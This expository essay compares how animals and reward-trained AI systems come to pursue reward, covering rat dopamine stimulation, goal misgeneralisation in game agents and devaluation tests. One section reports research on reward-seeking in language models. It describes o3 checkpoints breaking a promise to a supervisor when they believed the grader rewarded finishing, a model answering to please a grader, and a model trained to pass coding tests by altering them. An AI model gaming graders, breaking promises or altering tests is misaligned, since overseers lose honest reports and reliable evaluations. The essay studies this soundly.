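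Optogenetics lets researchers stimulate only dopamine neurons. *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* reports that mice quickly learned to press a lever for five seconds of stimulation at 50 pulses a second. When the experimenters moved the stimulation to a lever that had previously done nothing, the three mice they tested switched to that lever.

To find out whether animals want the stimulation or are merely reinforced by it, Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons*, designed an experiment with three steps:

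1. **Sounds.** Rats learned that one sound came with sugar pellets and another with one-second bursts of dopamine stimulation. Six rats received 20 Hz stimulation, close to the natural firing rate during a prediction error, and five received 50 Hz, which is well above it.
2. **Levers.** The rats could press one lever for pellets and another for stimulation. At first every press worked, but later they needed an average of five presses and then ten.
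3. **Test.** The experimenters played the sounds with both levers available but delivered nothing. A sound that makes a rat expect a particular reward should increase pressing on the lever for that reward. A sound that has only acquired general value should increase pressing on both.

The rats stimulated at 20 Hz pressed for stimulation when every press produced it. When each stimulation took more presses, they no longer pressed reliably for it, though they kept working for pellets. The sound that had come with stimulation did not make them press either lever more. The rats stimulated at 50 Hz worked about as hard for stimulation as for pellets, and the sound made them press the stimulation lever in particular. They treated the strong stimulation as a specific reward, much like food.

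In nine other rats, the weaker stimulation (20 Hz bursts at the moment of reward) overcame the blocking effect, so the rats learned about a sound they would otherwise have ignored. When the experimenters then devalued the food that had followed this sound, the rats responded less to the sound, so they had learned which food it predicted. A dopamine burst at a roughly natural rate can therefore help a rat learn about food without being something the rat will work hard to get.

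The 20 Hz stimulation may be a small reward, not worth ten presses. Rats poked their noses into a port very often when every poke delivered it, and the stimulation released less dopamine than a food pellet did. With only six rats, the experimenters could also have missed a weak effect of the sound.

The 50 Hz result shows that an animal can come to pursue something close to its own learning signal once it has experienced a strong version of that signal and found an action that produces it. Rats do not normally have a lever that does this. Millard and colleagues suggest that the nearest everyday equivalent may be drug use, in which people may seek a specific experience. This fits Turner's view that learning from reward can lead a learner to want reward, but does not have to.

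### The coin at the end of the level

Artificial networks can also end up pursuing something other than what their designers rewarded. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall.

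The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a learner remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what earned reward in training.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it quite often. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the changed levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. That small difference might only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

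The agent in the 2021 study had a critic, which estimated future reward, and an actor, which chose the moves. The critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues then changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. The critic still gave the highest value to the position just before the wall, but the actor went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. The two parts had learned different things from the same rewards, and neither had learned to get the coin. Even if the agent had used its learned values to plan, as in Byrnes's design, it would have planned to reach the wall rather than the coin.

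In another game, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes they even tried to reach the pictures of keys they had already collected, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

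"Goal" has a weak meaning in these experiments. Langosco and colleagues count a network as pursuing a goal if its behaviour fits the pursuit of some reward better than it fits an arbitrary fixed policy. By this standard, running right is a goal, although it could be just a triggered response. The agents that collect keys look more purposeful, since keys can be anywhere in the maze, but the researchers did not test whether these agents predicted what collecting keys would achieve.

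More varied training largely solved the problem. The agent became much more likely to get the coin when just 2 per cent of the training levels had it in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them everywhere. The reward function hadn't changed. The extra variety worked because running right no longer earned as much reward as going for the coin.

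### Preferences that depend on history

Langosco and colleagues chose cases in which one obvious substitute accompanied the reward. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested whether it is possible to predict more generally what a network will pursue. They trained 108 agents in small mazes, each containing an object with one of three colours and one of four shapes. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents learned to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross. The other 96 went through a second stage of training with a red or black object as the goal.

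The researchers then had every agent choose between two objects, testing all 276 possible pairs from a set of 24. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training. Each agent faced each pair in 100 mazes.

Nothing in training required consistent choices between objects, so the agents might have chosen erratically. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

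P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The predicted probability of choosing an object is 50 per cent when the two scores are equal and 73 per cent when its score is higher by 1. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, then used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. These predictions were correct for 89.73 per cent of the pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even between objects that had never brought them any reward.

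These preferences depended on the whole history of training. Features of the first goal, such as its shape, kept some of their value after the second stage, even when they no longer earned reward. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value and the new goal's other feature gained less than it otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explain this with a model partly inspired by Rescorla's work on animal learning. An object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training adjusts the feature values until the goal's value reaches a target level. Suppose the target is 4, all values start at 0, and the values of colour and shape change equally fast. An agent trained on red crosses ends up with a value of 2 for red and 2 for the cross shape. When it then trains on red rings, they start with a value of 2 because they are red. Training splits the remaining 2 equally between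 colour and shape, raising red to 3 and the ring shape to 1.

If the first goal had been a black cross, red and the ring would each have gained 2. The ring gains less after red crosses, which is a form of blocking. An agent can also prefer a goal from the first stage to a more recent one. The first agent should choose a black cross over a black ring about 73 per cent of the time, because the cross still has a value of 2 and the ring only 1.

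The full model lets agents learn about different features at different speeds and lets features affect one another, because the agents' preferences tended to depend more on shape than on colour. It describes each agent with 10 changing numbers, although each network has 4.8 million weights. Once fitted to agents with one stage of training, the model could predict the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to matter less than which goals the agent has had.

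Each training sequence produced only one agent, and all the agents used the same type of network and learning algorithm. The scores also measure only the agents' choices, not the process that produced them. Still, the experiment makes it unlikely that goal misgeneralisation is just random failure. Past rewards leave an agent with preferences that are often predictable from its training history and that can differ from what it was most recently rewarded for.

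### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The experiments with the coin and maze agents don't show whether a network would pursue reward if it had information about it. These agents received only pictures of their games, which contained no grader. Language models, however, can have a lot of information about how developers train and test them.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI-testing organisation Apollo Research tested whether such knowledge guides behaviour. A reward-seeker acts on its beliefs about the grader. When the grader rewards exactly what the developers intend, a reward-seeker behaves just like a model that follows the developers' intentions, so the researchers changed what models believed about the grader to distinguish the two.

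They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook passages. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) and users who prefer loops, which do the same job. For the other copy, they reversed the preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Højmark and colleagues then measured how often each copy wrote comprehensions:

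grader gap = rate when the grader prefers them and users do not − rate when users prefer them and the grader does not

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A gap of zero means that the grader and users have equal influence, and a negative gap means that users have more.

The two parties have to want different things. Early experiments changed the models' beliefs about only one party's preferences, and the models often inferred that others wanted the same thing. Writing more comprehensions could therefore have been an attempt to please users.

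The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, using three choices of coding style in 14 tests. On average, the gap between the grader and each of these opponents grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, while gaps in pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was uneven, and in one test the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

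The researchers then applied the method to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise when grader rewards finishing | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty | Gap |
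|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading that the grader rewards finishing. Most of its gap therefore came from being more honest after reading that honesty was rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify records, showed the same pattern.

The models sometimes reason openly about the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answered 4. The researchers chose this example because it was striking, so it does not show how common such behaviour is.

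Training that rewarded cheating increased the grader gap much more in one model than in another. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks that it could pass by altering the tests. The trained model's average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The documents never mentioned the tricks it had learned, so it had apparently acquired a wider tendency to do what graders reward. In another model, Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training raised the gap only from 2 to 15 points.

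### How good is the measurement?

To check that the method does not always favour the grader, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In simple Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. In three other tests, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader over users, possibly because the original model already did.

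The late o3 checkpoint might also have a larger gap because it reasons more about the invented facts. The researchers therefore counted only the attempts in which the model's written reasoning recalled those facts correctly. The average gap still grew, but this restriction left at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's attempts in each of ten tests. The gap also grew when they compared attempts with similar amounts of reasoning, and when they used raw percentages instead of their usual log-odds scale. All four checkpoints could accurately answer direct questions about what they had learned.

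Another explanation, which is harder to exclude, is that becoming a better programmer might lead a model to associate coding style more closely with graders than with company leaders. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing cases where the grader conflicts with Python's official style guide, but have not yet done so.

The results come from selected checkpoints of a single training run, before safety training, so they do not show how the released o3 behaves. Højmark and colleagues also cite a report by Anthropic that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

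The measure also does not distinguish a model that wants a grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Both kinds of model would follow the grader while it had power over them, but they might behave very differently once it did not. A large gap also does not show that a model would pass Turner's test by choosing reward over a finished task, because a model can produce what the grader likes without caring about reward for its own sake.

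### When each pattern appears

Reward-trained networks can come to pursue substitutes for what earned reward, and can also come to follow the grader. Substitutes are likely when a feature reliably accompanies reward in training and is easier to learn than the intended goal, as the right-hand end of the level was. Earlier training also matters, because features that have already gained value can keep it and leave less value for new ones to gain.

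A network must be able to represent the grader in order to follow it, so pretrained language models are much better candidates than maze agents. The tendency to follow the grader grew with further reinforcement in the o3 run, and it grew in Redwood's models when cheating was rewarded. The difference between gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 shows that researchers cannot yet predict how strong the tendency will be in a given model.

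More varied training may have opposite effects on the two patterns. It corrected the coin agent because running right was no longer rewarded in some levels. But doing what the grader rewards is reinforced in every training task, however varied, and *Physics of RL* predicts that variety could strengthen reward-seeking. The o3 checkpoints don't provide a test of that prediction, because they show the effect of more training, not of more varied training.

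## Do reward-trained systems pass the tests applied to animals?

Experimenters could test a trained network as they test rats, by making an outcome unwanted and seeing whether the network still works for it. Changing the reward takes only one edit to a computer program, but many trained networks cannot detect that edit, so a pass or a failure would not mean the same thing as it does for a rat.

### One test, three learners

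*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates the test in three phases. First, an artificial agent earns a reward of 1 by pressing a lever and then going to the food tray. Next, poison makes the food worth −1. Finally, the researchers check whether the agent still presses. Suppose the agent gets the poisoned food without pressing, and the researchers switch off all learning before the test.

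An agent with a table of cached values keeps pressing because the poisoned food lowers the stored value of eating to −1 but leaves the value of pressing at 1. The agent would refuse to eat any food that arrived.

A planner stops pressing because its model predicts that pressing leads to food and that eating the food now brings a reward of −1. A learner with the successor representation that Carvalho and colleagues describe would also stop.

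The third learner is a network trained with a model-free algorithm. After training, researchers freeze its weights and change the reward function so that eating earns −1 instead of 1. Reward affected the network only by adjusting its weights, which are now fixed, so it responds to the same lever input by pressing as before. It would do so even if it contained an excellent planner, just as a rat would keep pressing if someone had poisoned its pellets and it had not yet tasted one.

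To devalue the food for a network with frozen weights, researchers have to change something it observes, such as a warning light, a hunger gauge or, for a language model, a sentence in the prompt. A pass is also hard to interpret, because the network may have learned in training to stop pressing whenever the light comes on.

| Learner | How researchers devalue the food | Does it keep pressing? | What the result shows |
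|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values | Give it poisoned food away from the lever | Yes | Pressing does not depend on what the food is worth |
| Planner | Give it poisoned food away from the lever | No | Pressing depends on knowledge of the outcome |
| Frozen network | Edit the reward function | Yes | Nothing, because the network cannot detect the edit |
| Frozen network | Turn on a light that signalled "don't press" in training | No | Perhaps only a trained response to the light |
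| Frozen network | Turn on a light that it has seen with poisoned food but never with the lever | Depends on the network | If it stops, that is good evidence of goal-directed action |

Leaving learning switched on would spoil the test, just as delivering food does with rats. *Distinct cortico-striatal compartments drive competition between adaptive and automatized behavior* describes a model of brain circuits that kept learning after the researchers cut the reward for a trained action to 20 per cent of its old value. At first the model's predicted reward was about 1 and it received 0.2, an error of about −0.8. Such errors can change a learner's choices even if it has not learned what its action produces.

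### An agent that needs water

An animal's needs also change how much it values food and water. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, looked for a similar effect in an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earned 1 point the first time it completed each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or mining a diamond. It also gained 0.1 points for each unit of health it recovered and lost 0.1 for each unit it lost. Its health fell slowly when it ran out of food, water or energy.

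The researchers trained the agent for 10 billion steps with a model-free algorithm, then froze it and studied its critic, the part that estimates future reward. They changed one feature of the situation at a time, such as whether there was water nearby, and recorded how the estimate changed. If the estimate was 2.1 with water nearby and 1.5 without, for example, the water added 0.6.

The researchers expected water to be worth most when the agent had 2 out of 9 health points and no water left in its body. They compared this case with three others, in which health, internal water or both were at 9. In 82 per cent of the situations they tested, water had a positive value in the first case and was worth more than in the other three. The figure for food was 83 per cent. If the four cases had been ranked at random, the expected one would have come first at most a quarter of the time.

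The critic had also learned some of the game's rules. The agent can mine a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. In 96 per cent of tests, the critic gave a higher value to having both a diamond nearby and the pickaxe than to having either one alone or neither. A critic that merely associated diamonds with reward would have valued a nearby diamond just as highly without the pickaxe.

To meet Heyes and Dickinson's desire criterion, an animal must act on what an outcome is worth to it. The water test covers only part of this. It shows that the critic's estimate of value depends on need, but the critic does not choose the agent's moves. In the CoinRun experiment, the critic gave a high value to the end wall, while the part that chose the moves sent the agent straight through it. Naderi and colleagues did not test whether a thirsty agent was more likely to go to the water.

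The agent had also been thirsty many times in training, and drinking had led to more reward. Its critic could therefore have learned directly that being low on water near a lake tends to lead to reward. The rats that suddenly approached the salt lever had probably never been short of salt before. A comparable test for the agent would give it a need it had never had in training.

The agent's choices are less like an animal's. In 69 per cent of 10,000 games it walked into lava, which ends the game without a penalty. Arithmetic can explain this behaviour, which Naderi and colleagues call depression and suicide. An agent in full health that has completed everything can earn more reward only by losing health and recovering it. With a discount factor of 0.99, losing a point of health now gives a reward of −0.1, and recovering it ten steps later is worth 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.09. The agent therefore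 loses about 0.01 if it carries on and nothing if it ends the game. The behaviour disappeared when the researchers added a penalty of 2 points for dying.

### Changing what a language model believes

Researchers can change what a language model believes without giving it any practice at the action they are testing. Højmark and colleagues did this by giving copies of a model opposite information about what its grader preferred. The copies wrote different code as a result. This is evidence for the belief criterion, because the copies' behaviour depended on what they believed the grader preferred.

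This is not a devaluation test, because the grader's approval was worth as much as before. To test devaluation, researchers could teach a model that the grader's scores no longer have any effect, then see whether it still writes what the grader likes. A model that wanted approval only as a means to something else should stop doing so.

Other experiments on reward-trained networks also test one criterion more than the other:

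| Experiment | What researchers changed | Criterion it bears on | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naderi and colleagues, Crafter agent | The agent's need for food and water | Desire, but only in the critic | Whether the agent acts on its needs |
| Højmark and colleagues, language models | Beliefs about what the grader prefers | Belief | Whether a model would stop if approval became worthless |
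| Brown and Young, maze agents | Which two objects the agent could choose between | Desire, in a weak sense | Whether the agent knows which moves lead to an object |
| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban network | The route the network had planned | Belief | Whether the network would stop if filled targets became worthless |

None of these experiments tests both criteria on the same network.

### Language models on the two-step task

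Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the two-step task as a story about spaceships that fly to planets where aliens hand over treasure or junk. In 200 simulations of 20 rounds each, GPT-3 became less likely to repeat its choice of ship after reaching treasure by the rare route and more likely to repeat it after reaching junk by that route, as a planner would.

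This result is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3 was much weaker than current models, and it learned by predicting text, so its choices are not evidence of the effects of reward training. The simple strategies that Akam and colleagues simulated could also have produced those choices.

GPT-3 did worse on a task closer to the belief criterion, which concerns the effects of an agent's own actions. It had to predict how many wine casks would contain substance C after someone added substance B. In one version, substance A caused both B and C, so adding B should not have affected C. In the other, B caused A and A caused C, so adding B should have increased the number of casks containing C. GPT-3 gave the same predictions in both versions, and Binz and Schulz concluded that its correct answers in the first were probably accidental.

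The version of the two-step task matters too. In the experiment by Demircan and colleagues, Llama's choices looked like those of a model-free learner. But in their version a given choice always led to the same place, so the task had none of the rare routes that can reveal planning. They also did not compare Llama with a model-based learner.

### When the subject has read about the experiment

Unlike a rat, a language model has learned from text that includes psychology papers and textbooks, many of which describe experiments and how people behave in them. The model can therefore give a human-like answer by continuing the description of an experiment in the usual way, whether or not it works out the consequences of its choices.

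GPT-3's answer to a famous logic puzzle shows why this is a concern. The puzzle asks which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. GPT-3 chose the right two when Binz and Schulz listed the cards in the usual order, but got one wrong when they changed the order.

Marc-André Schulz and Pauline Scheuber propose a way to check for this in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*. They ask language models from other developers to predict what a person would do in the experiment. In an earlier study, GPT-4 had scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about a traumatic event, and lower again after reading a relaxation exercise. Three of the other models predicted both changes and their approximate size. The study therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4 had an anxiety-like state or was continuing familiar text, since either could produce the same answers.

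If training by reward has changed a model's weights, other models have no text to base a prediction on. Schulz and Scheuber suggest using a "told copy", a copy of the model from before the training that reads a description of the training instead of going through it. If the told copy behaves like the trained one, the experiment cannot show that the rewards did anything a description could not do. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced similar states in them. None of the studies of text-trained machines had used a test to rule out this kind of explanation.

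### Predicting people's choices

Researchers made Centaur, a language model that predicts human behaviour, by further training Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted people's choices in the two-step task well, even when the task's story was about flying carpets instead of spaceships. Its developers present it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition.

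Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object that Centaur's success is unsurprising, because its training rewarded only agreement with human choices. They gave five other language models a description of the two-step task and had them predict 300 human choices. They asked about each choice 150 times and used the share of answers that matched the person's choice as the model's estimated probability for that choice. These models predicted the choices about as well as Centaur did, without the extra training on human data. The comparison is only approximate, because Centaur's probabilities came directly from the model and not from repeated answers.

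Da Pelo and colleagues also argue that Centaur does not really plan, partly because it has no explicit representation of which choice leads where. This argument is weaker, because the Sokoban networks had no built-in model of their game either, and researchers found their plans only by looking inside the networks. Still, a model can predict that a person will go back for treasure without having any tendency to seek treasure, so accurate predictions of human choices are poor evidence that the model has goals.

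### A devaluation experiment for machines

Schulz and Scheuber also describe how to run a devaluation experiment on an artificial agent, but nobody appears to have done so yet. The aim is to learn about compulsive behaviour. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder are more likely than other people to keep responding for outcomes they know have become worthless, possibly because their goal-directed control is too weak or their habits are too strong.

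The experiment would work like this:

1. Make two identical copies of an agent and reward both for giving the right response to each cue. Train one briefly and the other for much longer.
2. Devalue one outcome. One way is to stop rewarding it during a separate phase, without announcing the change. The other is to tell the agent that it no longer has any value.
3. Test the agents without feedback, so that they cannot learn during the test.
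4. Test whether each agent knows which outcome each response earns.
5. Silence the pathway inside the agent that links cues directly to responses, and repeat the test.

Suppose an agent keeps responding for the worthless outcome. The two explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Brief and extended training | Knowledge of outcomes | After silencing the pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | The agent fails after either | Poor | The agent still fails |
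| Strong habits | The agent fails only after extended training | Good | The agent passes |

The last column is the most informative. A language model may show habits after long practice because its training text described this effect. Silencing a pathway changes the network but not the text it receives, so any resulting change in behaviour must come from the network.

The second step is difficult. If the agent's weights are frozen, setting the reward to zero has no effect. If they can change during the separate phase, the new training might weaken the response directly, because the same weights may both produce the response and store knowledge of its outcome. Telling the agent about the change avoids this problem, but the result then depends on how well the agent uses text.

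Silencing also requires an agent whose habits and goal-directed control are in different places. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, show that such an agent is possible. Theirs has two recurrent networks that receive the same inputs. One proposes a default action and the other can override it. Training maximises

reward − λ × (complexity of the default network + difference between the two networks' choices)

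where λ sets how much simplicity matters. The default network therefore learns only simple behaviour that is often useful, and the other network handles the exceptions.

Moskovitz and colleagues trained the agent to go to whichever of two places a cue indicated, and the cue indicated one place more often than the other. After training, only the overriding network represented the cue. When they removed that network, the agent ignored the cue and always went to the more common place. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex behaved similarly, pressing levers without regard to the food's value. But Moskovitz and colleagues did not devalue either place, and they silenced the goal-sensitive part, whereas the proposal would silence the habitual one. An ordinary language model may not have separate habitual and goal-sensitive parts.

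Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, come closer to a devaluation test. Their simulated robot navigates by camera. A habitual system computes an action from what the camera shows, and a goal-directed system searches for actions that should lead to a particular view, the goal image. The robot averages the two systems' outputs, weighting each by 1 divided by its variance. If the variance is 0.04 for the habitual system and 0.01 for the goal-directed one, the weights are 25 and 100, so the goal-directed system has 80 per cent of the total weight. If practice then reduces the habitual variance to 0.0025, the habitual weight rises to 400 and the goal-directed share falls to 20 per cent.

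Han and colleagues simulated devaluation by switching the goal image, and like Adams's rats, the robot was more goal-directed after less training. But reward alone did not create this ability. The network also learned by predicting the camera's images, and the researchers wrote a rule that took the goal image from the places that had brought the most reward. Similarly, Mannella, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2016), in *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation*, built a model of the brain in which the value of a food depends on whether the animal is full. Such models test theories of how rats pass the test, but they don't show that a network would learn to pass it from reward.

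### Is a reinforcement learner an agent?

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that reinforcement learners are agents in a minimal sense. Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory, in which a bird acts when it has learned to peck at red pellets because its visual system can detect them. By that standard, a network that has learned to label photographs of pandas would also be an agent, although it pursues no goal.

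Butlin therefore adds the condition that the learning must be sensitive to how an output affects later inputs, and must serve to improve feedback over a whole series of steps. A program that learns to play Atari games meets this condition because a move can affect the points it is able to score later. A network that labels photographs does not, because its label doesn't affect which photograph comes next.

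The condition concerns a system's history, so a network that met it during training remains an agent after its weights are frozen. A pretrained language model isn't an agent, because its predictions during pretraining don't affect the text that follows. Training with GRPO probably changes this, since each token the model writes becomes part of its next input and the score depends on the whole answer.

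Minimal agency differs from goal-directed action as psychologists define it. The table of cached values in the first example meets Butlin's conditions but fails the devaluation test. A planner whose programmer supplied a complete model of the world could pass the test, but Butlin would not count it as an agent because it has learned nothing.

One objection is that a system's history should not matter so much to whether it is an agent. If engineers trained a second network to copy every move of a reinforcement learner, the two would behave identically, but Butlin would count only the original as an agent. No behavioural test could then distinguish the agent from the copy. Butlin accepts this, arguing that whether an output counts as an action depends on why the system came to produce it. A critic could instead require an agent to reason at the moment of acting. Butlin replies that the Atari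 player does hardly more reasoning at that moment than the network that labels photographs, although the two produce their outputs for very different reasons.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defends a stricter definition, in which an agent must be able to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. The planner meets this requirement, unlike the table of cached values. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, makes a similar distinction among agents, arguing that those that use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something that could reasonably be called acting for reasons.

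### Intent without a model

Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that even a model-free agent can have intent. They use a definition from legal philosophy, in which a person intends an outcome if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. They suggest that an agent's reward function could count as its desire, and that its policy could stand in for the belief if training made an action more likely because that action tended to bring about the rewarded outcome.

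They admit that this may stretch the word "belief" too far, since a model-free agent cannot predict what its action will change. They therefore consider another test, in which an agent intends an outcome if its action would count as a failure without that outcome. An agent with a value function might show such an intention through something like disappointment when things turn out worse than it estimated.

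The CoinRun agent is a problem for this argument. Its reward function gave reward only for the coin, so by the first definition it intended to get the coin, which it generally ignored. Its critic gave the highest value to the end of the level, so by the second test it intended to get there. The two tests give different answers because a reward function describes how someone trained the agent, and the trained agent may have learned to pursue something else. Ashton and Franklin partly allow for this by suggesting that a model-free agent may have intent only in combination with its training environment, but then the intent no longer belongs to the agent alone.

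They also point out that people act intentionally out of habit without thinking about it each time. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because Markus Schlosser, the philosopher they rely on, requires the person to have consciously formed a relevant intention at some point. Nothing in model-free training produces such an intention.

### Why an agent need not have a mind

A table with two numbers, one for pressing and one for waiting, can nearly meet Butlin's conditions. If pressing also changes what the learner sees next, and the learner updates the table from later rewards, the table meets them. Few people would say that such a table has a mind. Butlin wanted to find the most basic difference between agents and everything else, and deliberately left out emotions and reflection on one's own motives.

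Legal intent does not require a single mind either, since courts also attribute it to organisations. Courts use it to help decide who is responsible for harm, and they could have good reasons to apply it to a program that feels and understands nothing. A devaluation test requires more than either of these, because the learner has to use what it knows about an outcome. But a short program would pass if it had one list of which actions lead to which outcomes and another of what each outcome is worth.
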